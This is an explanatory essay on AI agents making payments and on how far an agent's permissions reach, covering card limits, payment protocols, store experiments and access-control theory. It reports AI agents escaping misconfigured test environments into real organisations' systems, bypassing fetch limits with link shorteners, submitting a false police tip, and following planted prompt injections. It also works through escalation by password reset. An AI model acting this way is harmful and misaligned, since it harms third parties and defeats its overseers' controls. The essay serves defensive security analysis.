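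A saved card is the easiest method to set up. If the employee has stored a card with the train operator, an agent in their signed-in browser can buy a ticket with one click, without needing the card number. Unless the operator or the bank asks for a further check, the only limit on the agent's spending is the card's limit.

A limited virtual card is an extra card number with its own spending cap and expiry date, and sometimes it works at only one shop. The bank checks these limits when the shop requests the money, so they apply regardless of what the model writes.

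An agent-specific card token is a substitute card number from the card network. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which uses these tokens, on 13 November 2026. The user stores a card once, then reviews each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the network then issues a token with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card.

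A cryptocurrency wallet uses a secret, called a private key, to sign transfers. Anyone with the key can usually send everything in the wallet, though some wallets run code that enforces limits.

The same payment method can let an agent prepare purchases or make them. ChatGPT Wallet currently lets agents only prepare purchases, but Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases within limits on amount, product category and time. Users may also stop approving each purchase as they use an agent more. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Forestell, a Visa executive, imagined a user approving a thousand purchases before the agent offers to stop asking.

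### What a 600-euro limit allows

The agent's exposure is the most it could spend, whether by mistake or because an attacker has misled it. Suppose a payment method has B euros behind it and a total cap of C, and allows n purchases of at most p euros each. The exposure is the smallest of three amounts:

exposure = min(B, C, n × p)

A limit that nobody has set counts as infinite. The trip should cost 396.80 euros, including local transport. If 25,000 euros are available behind each method, the results are:

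| Payment method | Exposure | Amount beyond the trip's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Card capped at 600 euros in total | €600 | €203.20 |
| Card capped at 600 euros per purchase, ten purchases allowed | €6,000 | €5,603.20 |
| Wallet with no cap | €25,000 | €24,603.20 |

Both cards could be described as having a 600-euro limit, but one exposes ten times as much money as the other. The per-purchase cap also doesn't enforce the trip's budget, since the agent could buy a fare for 400 euros and a room for 400 without exceeding the cap. A cap that renews has a similar problem. If the employee sets it at 600 euros a month and forgets about the card for a year, the exposure is 7,200 euros.

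The employee could also use two virtual cards, one that works only at the train operator and one only at the hotel, each capped at 200 euros. That lowers the possible loss to 400 euros and stops an attacker from sending the money to another business. But the agent can't book a different hotel if the room sells out.

Real products can leave unclear what a spending limit applies to. On 21 October, Walmart announced separate profiles for customers' agents, with example limits of $50, $100 and $200. By default, the customer approves every purchase, and Walmart may ask for approval even below the limit, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). A customer would need to check whether a $100 limit applies to each order, each month or the life of the profile.

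### Payments that can and can't be reversed

When a buyer pays by card, the shop requests the money from the buyer's bank. If the buyer later disputes the charge and wins, the bank takes the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. With a cryptocurrency transfer, the payer sends the money, and once the network has confirmed the transfer, normally only the recipient can send the money back. A bank can sometimes recall a bank transfer, but it often needs the recipient's cooperation.

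A high spending limit can therefore be safer than a low one if the payments can be reversed. If a thief misuses the card with the 6,000-euro exposure and the employee reports it promptly, the bank may refund the full amount, whereas 600 euros sent to a thief from a cryptocurrency wallet probably can't be recovered.

Chargebacks are much less useful when the agent makes the mistake. If it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, the operator has supplied what the agent ordered, so the employee depends on the operator's refund terms even if the payment method allows chargebacks.

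### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It lets shops and payment companies check that a user authorized an agent's purchase. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. The shopping agent finds and buys the item, and the merchant sells it. A credential provider supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor handles the charge. The user gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model.

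If the employee is present, the hotel booking goes as follows:

1. Checkout: the hotel sends the agent a description of the room, dates and price, with the hotel's digital signature.
2. Mandates: the agent prepares a checkout mandate, which covers what it is buying, and a payment mandate, which covers how it will pay. Each contains a hash of the hotel's checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
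3. Consent: the trusted surface displays the purchase, and the employee approves and signs both mandates.
4. Credential: the agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider. If the mandate passes its checks, the provider returns a payment credential for this purchase.
5. Payment: the agent sends that credential and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel compares the hash with its own checkout, and its processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase.
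6. Receipts: the hotel and the processor return receipts that record whether they accepted the mandates.

The employee can refuse at the third step, the credential provider at the fourth, and the hotel or its processor at the fifth. If the hotel changed the price from 193 to 209 euros after the employee signed, the hashes would no longer match.

If the employee won't be present for the purchase, they sign "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and constraints, such as a room for 3 November at no more than 200 euros. Once the agent finds a room, it signs the final mandates with its own key and presents both sets. The hotel and the payment companies then use ordinary code to check that the purchase meets the constraints. The agent must show each party only the constraints that party needs, so the hotel doesn't have to see the employee's whole travel budget.

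When an agent books the trip through AP2, it writes the mandates after interpreting the employee's request, so a misreading can end up in the document the employee signs. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents signed intent as the answer to purchases based on an agent's hallucinations. That is only partly convincing, because the signature helps only if the employee notices the wrong month or the unwanted breakfast before signing.

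The other weakness is that an agent could try to use one open mandate for several purchases, which would turn a total limit into a per-purchase limit. AP2 prohibits the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless a party has rejected the previous attempt. But the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it would be unwise to rely on the agent to follow this rule. The credential provider can better keep count, since it has to approve each payment.

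There is little evidence so far of autonomous purchases through AP2. The project's sample programs use simulated payment providers, and its documentation still describes truly autonomous buying as coming in the near future. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance for further development.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe, a payment company, released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025 to let people buy from shops inside ChatGPT. It relies less on signed evidence from the buyer and more on a restricted payment token. OpenAI's *Key concepts* and related documents describe the process:

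1. The buyer selects an item and confirms the purchase in ChatGPT.
2. OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum amount and an expiry time, both based on what the buyer selected.
3. The shop's payment provider receives the request and returns a token.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which accepts or declines the order and charges the buyer through its usual provider.

The shop receives the order and a token that works only within those limits. Large merchants certified to store card details can receive the payment details directly. In this process, the buyer doesn't sign a mandate that the shop can verify, so the shop relies on OpenAI and the payment provider for evidence of consent.

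The buyer, the payment provider and the shop can each stop the purchase. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol site, a shop can also accept or refuse orders based on the agent or the transaction. The shop, not OpenAI, is the seller, so it remains responsible for delivery and customer service.

Eco, a payments company, reports that OpenAI retired ChatGPT's Instant Checkout in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it. ACP, the protocol built for Instant Checkout, has outlasted it, and Eco dates the latest stable version to 17 April 2026.

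### Card networks, x402 and adoption

ChatGPT Wallet's tokens work in existing checkouts, so shops do not have to adopt a new protocol. American Express, Mastercard and Visa take part. Visa and OpenAI had announced plans in June for spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, as Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports. Mastercard has announced a service that lets agents buy things for businesses, such as advertising for a coffee shop.

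x402 is a standard for small cryptocurrency payments between programs. It takes its name from 402, a web code that means "payment required". A service responds to a request with this code and a price, the agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent sends the request again with the payment attached. This suits an agent that buys one piece of data for a few cents, but the hotel would first have to accept cryptocurrency.

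An agent with a working payment method may still be unable to buy something. Fraud systems may decline the purchase because it looks like an automated attack, and some companies refuse agents deliberately. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) lists Delta, United Airlines and Amazon among those that ban agent purchases. The employee would have to complete the booking for a flight on either airline.

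Most shoppers also want to make the final decision themselves. In an Okta survey cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without review, while 31% said they were likely to. The size of the market is less clear. Digiday gives an eMarketer forecast that US sales will be $1.44 billion in 2026, grow by about 11% a year at first, and reach $2.17 trillion by 2030, so at least one of the units must be wrong.

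ChatGPT Wallet itself is open only to some US subscribers to the ChatGPT Pro plan.

### Experiments with agents and money

#### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, researched products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with staff over Slack. The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes below cost, gave away items and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind.

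The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had better search, customer records and a display of what each item had cost. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable despite the new agent. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that US law prohibits onion futures.

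The two phases show that an agent can do much of the routine work of a small shop when it has suitable tools and procedures. They can't show how much each change helped, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions together. The second phase also provides little evidence about unsupervised spending, because Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a person checked every purchase. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who later tested both setups in their newsroom, still found ways to get free goods.

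#### Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. The researchers scored a purchase by the customer's utility:

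utility = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value was twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so an agent that buys the right one for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. If the agent spends $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted, fit is 0 and it scores 0 − 18 = −18.

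GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best matches, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model and market. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, although GPT-4.1 in the contractor market accepted the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third. Accepting the first offer costs nothing if the later ones are no better, but the trip agent could easily overpay if the cheaper hotel replies second.

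In another test, businesses put false awards, invented reviews or prompt injections in their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations, but the injections often made GPT-4o send all its payments to the dishonest business.

The experiment had a known best result to compare the agents' results against, which a real market doesn't have. But the customers, businesses and money were all simulated, and nobody could leave a review, ask for a refund or learn from a bad purchase. The models are also at least a year old now.

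#### Project Deal

In the next trial, in December 2025, Anthropic had agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated over Slack without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

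Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, although only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, differences of roughly 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20.

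The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A customer's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an agent got a good price. Even at a good price, a purchase may not be useful. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

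The deals were between volunteers at one company, who had good reason to treat each other well. The agents agreed on prices but didn't move any money, and Anthropic settled the balances afterwards with gift cards. The experiment tested negotiation without approval, but it didn't test whether an agent can safely hold a card or wallet when dealing with strangers.

### Who pays for a mistake

Visa intends to handle disputes about agents' purchases as it does other disputes, by asking whether the customer meant to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell told Global News that this might change if both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem," a description that covers an agent's mistake.

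Suppose the employee approves 193 euros and the hotel charges 209. The merchant has processed the payment incorrectly, so the employee has a strong case for getting the difference back. If a thief uses the card token, the employee can dispute the charge as unauthorized, just as they could with a stolen card.

If the agent selects October instead of November and the employee approves the purchase without noticing, the employee will probably lose the money unless the hotel agrees to cancel. ChatGPT Wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes, but it also records the approval, which can help the hotel as much as the employee.

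The hardest case is an agent that stays within the limits an employee set but books a hotel room for the wrong month without asking. The employee authorized the agent to spend but didn't want this room, and the hotel did nothing wrong. In June 2026, The Next Web still described who bears such a loss as unresolved. Banks worry that they will face the resulting claims, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*.

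AP2's mandates would help establish what happened. If the employee's constraints specified November, the hotel should have rejected the October booking, and the signed documents would prove it. If the constraints specified only a price, the booking would satisfy all of them. Under AP2, the card network or whoever else settles the dispute decides who pays.

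## How far a set of permissions extends

The trip agent could by now hold a calendar token, access to the employee's mailbox, a browser and a card. Each comes with its own list of permitted operations, but reading the lists one at a time doesn't tell the employee what the agent could do with all of them. A short argument suggests that together they at least set a limit:

1. An agent affects the world only through operations that something else carries out for it.
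2. Every operation runs under some set of permissions, and those permissions bound it.
3. So the agent's effects lie within what its permissions allow.
4. Within that limit, the model's ability decides what the agent achieves.

If this argument is right, a company can contain an agent by limiting its access, even if nobody understands the agent's underlying model. Much of the argument is sound, but every step needs some correction, and the third needs a lot.

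### Effects through people

The first step leaves out the people who read what the agent writes. Suppose an agent with no tools tells the employee, "The meeting has moved to the 17th, so you should cancel the room." If the employee believes it, they will cancel the room, even though the agent only put text on a screen. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the agents only exchanged messages, and employees then handed over their belongings.

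Counting the display of a message as an operation could rescue the step, but the operation's effects would then include whatever the reader does next. The reader acts with their own permissions, which may be far wider than the agent's. A message to a system administrator can lead to changes that none of the agent's tools could make. People can ask questions or refuse, so this route is less dependable than a tool call. Even so, a list of tools describes only part of what an agent can bring about, because the rest depends on who reads its output and how readily they act on it.

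### Intended and actual boundaries

The second step is true only of the permissions that systems actually enforce, and these may differ from the ones people had in mind.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests of how well Claude models could break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told that everything was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments. The models got into the real systems of three organisations, and in the worst incident they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

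Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found the incidents in six of them, the earliest in April. When it disclosed the incidents, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The models ran without the filters that Anthropic applies to its public products, which the company says would have blocked this behaviour.

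The test environment allowed connections that its operators believed they had blocked, and the organisations' own systems were so poorly protected that basic techniques were enough to get in. In both places the software enforced a set of permissions that nobody had intended. The second step therefore holds if "permissions" means what the systems really allow, but it is then less useful to an administrator, because a network diagram, a supplier contract or a sentence in the model's instructions can be wrong about what that is.

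Anthropic admits in a follow-up a month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim such as "You do not have internet access" may be false. When Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

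A correctly set boundary can also have a flaw that lets an agent through. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Even an accurate list of permissions would not have shown that route.

### Permission and authority

The third step assumes that an agent's permissions stay the same and that nobody else's permissions matter. The computer scientist Mark Miller explained what is wrong with this assumption long before language-model agents existed. His doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do directly to the things it has access to, while its authority covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs it may interact with.

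In Miller's example, Alice has permission to write to a computer's password file and Bob does not. But Bob has permission to send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks into the file. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file without having permission to write to it. His authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour. If she starts to check his requests, his authority shrinks, even though everyone's permissions stay the same. The office assistant that revealed a colleague's hospital appointment was in Alice's position and is an example of a confused deputy.

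An agent can also use its permissions to gain more. If it can read a mailbox, it can often reset the password of an account linked to that mailbox and get all of that account's permissions.

Someone deciding what to give an agent would like to know its eventual authority, meaning everything it will be in a position to cause. Nobody can generally calculate that, since it depends on what every program involved will do. Miller's answer is to calculate something larger that certainly contains it:

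| What to calculate | How hard it is | Safe to rely on? |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held now | Trivial | No, it misses indirect routes |
| Permissions held eventually | Intractable | No, for the same reason |
| Eventual authority | Intractable | Yes |
| Upper bound that counts on how some programs behave | Feasible with some work | Yes |
| Upper bound from the arrangement of permissions alone | Easy | Yes, but it rules out too much |

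An upper bound on the effects an agent can cause reliably rules out any effect outside it, but the agent may or may not be able to cause a given effect inside it.

Suppose the trip agent may submit invoices to a payment program that can draw on the company's bank account. Judging by the permissions alone, the agent might be able to cause any payment from that account. If the company can rely on the payment program to pay only invoices that match an approved order, the agent can cause only those payments. This reasoning works for ordinary code that somebody has tested, but much less well if the payment program is another language model, because a cleverly worded invoice may change what the model does. The cautious assumption about the agent's own model is that it might do anything its permissions allow, so tighter limits have to come from the software around it.

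Miller's definitions were informal. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions for a small programming language, including definitions of the bounds.

### The trip agent's reach

An agent's reach is what it can obtain by applying its permissions again and again, including the permissions it picks up on the way. Let P₀ be its access at the start, and let N(P) be all the permissions that someone holding the set P could gain in one more step. Each round adds the new permissions to the old ones:

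Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ ∪ N(Pₙ)

The calculation stops when a round adds no new permissions. The reach is everything the final set permits, plus whatever other people and programs would do at the agent's request.

Suppose the trip agent starts with permission to read and change the calendar, to read and send the employee's mail, and to use a browser that isn't signed in to anything. It also has a virtual card that works at any shop, with a total cap of 600 euros. With some assumptions about the employee's other accounts, the rounds might go like this:

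| Round | What the agent could gain | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's accounts with a train operator and a file-storage service | Password resets, using the mailbox and the browser |
| 1 | Paid online services, such as a rented server | The card and the browser |
| 2 | Train tickets beyond the 600-euro cap | A card saved in the train operator's account |
| 2 | A key to the company's customer database | An old configuration file in the storage account |
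| 3 | Permission to read and change customer records | The key |
| 4 | Nothing new | |

Every row in the table is uncertain. For example, the storage service may ask for a code from the employee's phone, or the key may have expired. But the original grant doesn't mention customers, and an administrator who approved "mail, calendar, browser and a 600-euro card" would probably be surprised to find them in the table. The spending cap is also weaker than it looked, because it limits only the virtual card and the agent has found another card.

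The table leaves out routes that go through people, because those routes don't change anyone's permissions. For example, the agent can send an invoice to the finance department from the employee's address. If finance pays it, the agent has caused a payment it had no permission to make.

Removing each permission in turn and repeating the calculation shows which one matters most. Without the calendar, nothing else in the table changes. Without the virtual card, the agent loses its 600 euros, but the rest of the table stays mostly the same. Without permission to read mail, the resets fail, so the agent loses the train account, the storage account and the customer records. It still has the calendar, the public web, 600 euros and the people it can write to. Most of the agent's reach therefore depends on reading mail, although this sounds like the mildest permission on the list because it changes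 nothing by itself.

Removing the browser has nearly the same effect, provided the agent has no shell or other means of requesting a reset and opening the link. The accounts come from the mailbox and the browser in combination, and neither would be enough alone. If R(A) is the reach of a set of permissions A, then

R(A ∪ B) ⊇ R(A) ∪ R(B),

and the left side can be much larger. A company that has one team approve mail access and another approve browsers can have two correct reviews and still miss the customer records.

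How the user hands over the materials for a task also makes a difference. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate this with two commands that copy a file on a Unix system:

```text
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

If a copying program receives only the names of two files, it has to find and open them itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. If the shell opens both files and passes them to the program, the program needs no other access. On ordinary systems, it gets the user's full access anyway. The same choice arises with an agent that plans a trip. It needs access to the user's calendar if the user says "Find two free days in my calendar", but not if the user says "I'm free on 3 and 4 November".

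Miller and Shapiro point out that the principle of least privilege could mean either the least permission or the least authority. The trip agent's permissions can be listed in one sentence, but its authority extends to the customer database.

### Whether anyone can calculate it

The table was easy to produce because the example has few accounts and simple rules. A large organisation has thousands of accounts, and rules about who may share, create or approve what. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can determine, for every such system, whether a given right could reach an account that should not have it.

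They represent a system as a table with a row for every subject (a user or a running program) and a column for every object (such as a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out basic operations, which enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give a colleague the right to read it.

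A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. A starting table is unsafe for that right if some sequence of commands ends in a leak, and otherwise it is safe. Leaks in this sense are often harmless, since people share files deliberately. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. In the trip example, this means deleting the employee, who can give away access to their own calendar, and checking what the agent and everyone else could do.

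The proof shows that a protection system can simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along a strip of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time by fixed rules. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell by a subject, and put the cells in order by having each subject own the next. They represent the symbol in a cell by a right that the cell's subject holds over itself. Another right represents the machine's current state, and it moves from subject to subject as the machine moves along the strip. Each rule of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs a new cell, a command creates a new subject. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so none can determine for every protection system whether a right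 will leak.

There is even one particular system for which no algorithm gives the right answer for all starting tables.

With restrictions, the question becomes decidable. In the case that Harrison and colleagues solved, every command performs only one basic operation. Commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent, so deleting things never helps to cause a leak. Creating many new subjects doesn't help either, because a single operation can't both create something and give it rights. The shortest route to a leak therefore has a maximum length. If there are g kinds of rights, s subjects and o objects (with the subjects counted among the objects), it takes at most

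g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1

steps. With four kinds of rights, three subjects and ten objects, that is 4 × 4 × 11 + 1 = 177, and a computer can search all the possibilities. The authors admit that this case isn't very realistic. Even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

If commands can perform several operations but can't create anything, the question is also decidable, because only finitely many tables are possible. But the time needed to answer it probably grows exponentially with the size of the system. Other restrictions allow a much faster answer. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

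It is possible to establish whether some systems are safe, though people often misread the 1976 result to mean that nobody ever can. Miller and Shapiro correct this in a footnote, where they mention at least three systems for which the question is decidable and call it "depressingly easy" to design rules that make it undecidable. Harrison and colleagues had made much the same point, and said their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems.

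No tool can give a correct yes or no for every possible arrangement of accounts and rules. For one arrangement, an administrator can get a correct "no" or a "maybe" by overestimating the access an agent could gain. Most of the difficulty comes from agents' power to create things. The trip agent's table had a fixed list of accounts, so the calculation had to end, but an agent that can open new accounts, issue new tokens or start further agents has no fixed list. One way around this is to treat all new accounts of the same kind as a single account with all their permissions combined. The calculation then ends, but more of the answers are "maybe".

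### Reach through other agents

A company with several agents has another reason to err on the high side when estimating how far each agent's permissions extend. Suppose the trip agent writes "Client visit, 3–4 November" into a shared travel calendar, and an expenses agent reads that calendar to decide which claims to accept. The trip agent can then affect which claims are accepted, even though neither agent has the other's credentials.

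*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to map such links. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results, which could contain a prompt injection. An agent can also have influence by approving access to data it can't read itself.

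Since nearly everything in a company may be linked to everything else, Parisel keeps only the links that span a large enough distance. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest part of the organisation that contains both:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of that part in the organisation, with 0 for the whole company and 1 for a department. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Suppose the travel calendar belongs to the sales department and the expenses agent also reads payment records in finance. Only the whole company contains both, so D is 0 and the distance is between 0.5 and 1. If the expenses agent read nothing outside sales, D would be 1 and the distance at most 0.25. A company that sets its threshold at 0.3 would keep the link on its map in the first case and drop it in the second.

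An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can influence through the remaining links. The number is useful for deciding which pairs of agents to look at first, but it shouldn't be treated as a measure of danger. It reflects how far apart two resources are on an organisation chart and doesn't measure how likely the expenses agent is to act on a strange calendar entry. Each company picks its own threshold, and Parisel supports the theory only with an illustrative example.

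### Ability within the limit

The fourth step is that ability decides what happens inside the limit. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes a system's capabilities from its affordances. Capabilities are what the system could do in suitable circumstances. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it currently has for influencing the world, and they determine which capabilities it can use. For example, a model that can write a perfect booking request has the capability to book a hotel, but it lacks the affordance if it has no connection to the hotel.

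How much tools help a given model depends on the task. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o4-mini model solved 92.7% of the problems in that year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition, without tools, and 99.5% when it could run Python code. The model could do most of that work in its own text, so running code added little. Tools mattered far more on ServiceNow's platform, where most of the work is changing records. Bechard and colleagues found that the models they tested there failed most tasks with a fixed list of tools and completed most of them with a command line.

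A test result describes a model together with the tools it had during the test. If a company finds that an agent can't do any serious damage and then gives it a browser, the finding no longer applies. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* recommends an audit of any proposal to change a system's affordances, such as a plan to connect it to the internet. This seems sensible for large changes but would be hard to keep up for small ones, because an employee can connect a new MCP server in a minute.

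How well the limit holds also depends on the model's ability, though the fourth step treats the two as separate. A more capable model finds routes through the limit that a weaker one would miss, such as the key in the old configuration file. With enough ability, it can also move the limit, as OpenAI's models did when they found an unknown flaw in their test environment. Miller's bounds don't cover this, because they describe what a system's rules allow and assume the system follows them. As models get better at finding flaws in software, that assumption becomes less reliable for boundaries made of software.

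To succeed at an action its permissions allow, an agent must attempt it as well as be capable of it.

With these corrections, the argument still supports limiting access, but its conclusion is weaker. An agent can affect only what it can reach through the permissions that systems actually enforce and through the people and programs it can influence, unless it finds a flaw in those systems.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

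Working out the full reach of a set of permissions is laborious, so some security specialists look for combinations known to be dangerous. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison called one of them the "lethal trifecta", and the name stuck. An agent has it if it can read private data, takes in content that strangers can write, and has some way to send information out.

An agent with any two of the three poses a fairly tolerable risk of leaks. If it reads no text from strangers, an attacker has no way to instruct it. If it has no outward channel, an attacker's instructions can't get the data out, and if it has no private data, there is nothing to leak. When an agent has all three, a stranger can hide a sentence in a hotel description that tells it to look up something in the employee's mail and send it to an address the stranger chooses, using only operations the agent has permission to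 perform.

The trip agent's permissions supply the three ingredients as follows:

| Permission | Private data | Strangers' text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Yes | Yes, in invitations | No |
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Browse the public web | No | Yes | Yes, through forms and web addresses |

A single mail tool that reads and sends completes the set, so counting tools does not help here. Surapani and colleagues describe an inbox as both something an agent needs authorization to read and a source of hostile instructions. They conclude that a decision about a tool call has to combine the record of who passed authority to whom, which is all an ordinary credential carries, with a record of where the content behind the request came from.

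In October 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't run without supervision, usually by a person who approves its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that follows a stranger's instruction to delete the employee's appointments, even though no information leaves the company.

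For the trip, one could follow the rule by splitting the work between two sessions. The first reads the calendar, can't send anything out, and hands two dates to the second. The second books the room using a browser and those dates, without access to the mailbox or calendar. The split works only if the handover is tightly limited. If the first session can pass along free text, that text can include an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation, which creates the kind of link between sessions that Parisel's map is meant to catch. A form with room for exactly two dates would prevent this.

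There are reasonable objections to both rules, most commonly that they forbid what makes agents useful. A personal assistant that can't read mail, look at websites and send replies in the same session is of limited use. Meta's exception for supervised agents only partly answers this objection, because someone who has approved twenty harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it.

It is also hard to tell which of these properties an agent has. An email from a colleague can contain untrusted text, such as a quote from a customer. Ways of sending data out are even easier to overlook. For example, opening a web page sends its address to a server, and the address can contain data. Anthropic limits the length of the requests that some of its page-fetching tools accept, partly to block injection attacks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits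 During Internal Tests*, several Claude models got around those limits with free link-shortening services.

The rules are also all-or-nothing. The same rules apply to an agent that can read one message and an agent that can read ten years of mail, regardless of how often either one acts. Surapani and colleagues write that one of the main gaps in existing mechanisms is the lack of limits on aggregation, meaning what a series of individually permitted calls adds up to.

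Finally, an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. In July 2026, during an internal Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a false tip, posing as someone who remembered seeing a person near the scene. As far as the published account shows, the task involved no private data, so the agent had two properties at most and would have passed both rules. Nobody had planted an instruction on the page. Anthropic believes the model was producing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. The model's instructions had ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the submission more than two months later and has since cut off live internet access for all its internal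 evaluations. The police department contained the damage by flagging the tip as spam and not passing it on to its investigators' crime centre.

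## How much access a task needs

The trip agent could get into a customer database mainly because it could read the employee's whole mailbox, which booking a two-day trip doesn't require. The usual standard for how much access an agent should have is least privilege. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote in 1975 that every program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." A program with fewer privileges can do less damage when it goes wrong or when someone misleads it.

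An agent's access needs are hard to predict because the model generates the agent's steps during the task. The programmer of a payroll program can tell from the code that it needs the salary table and a printer every month. But when an employee asks an agent to book a trip in November, nobody knows yet which days are free, which hotel has a room or whether the hotel's site requires an account. Whoever grants access at that point has to guess what the agent will need or grant enough for every course the work might take.

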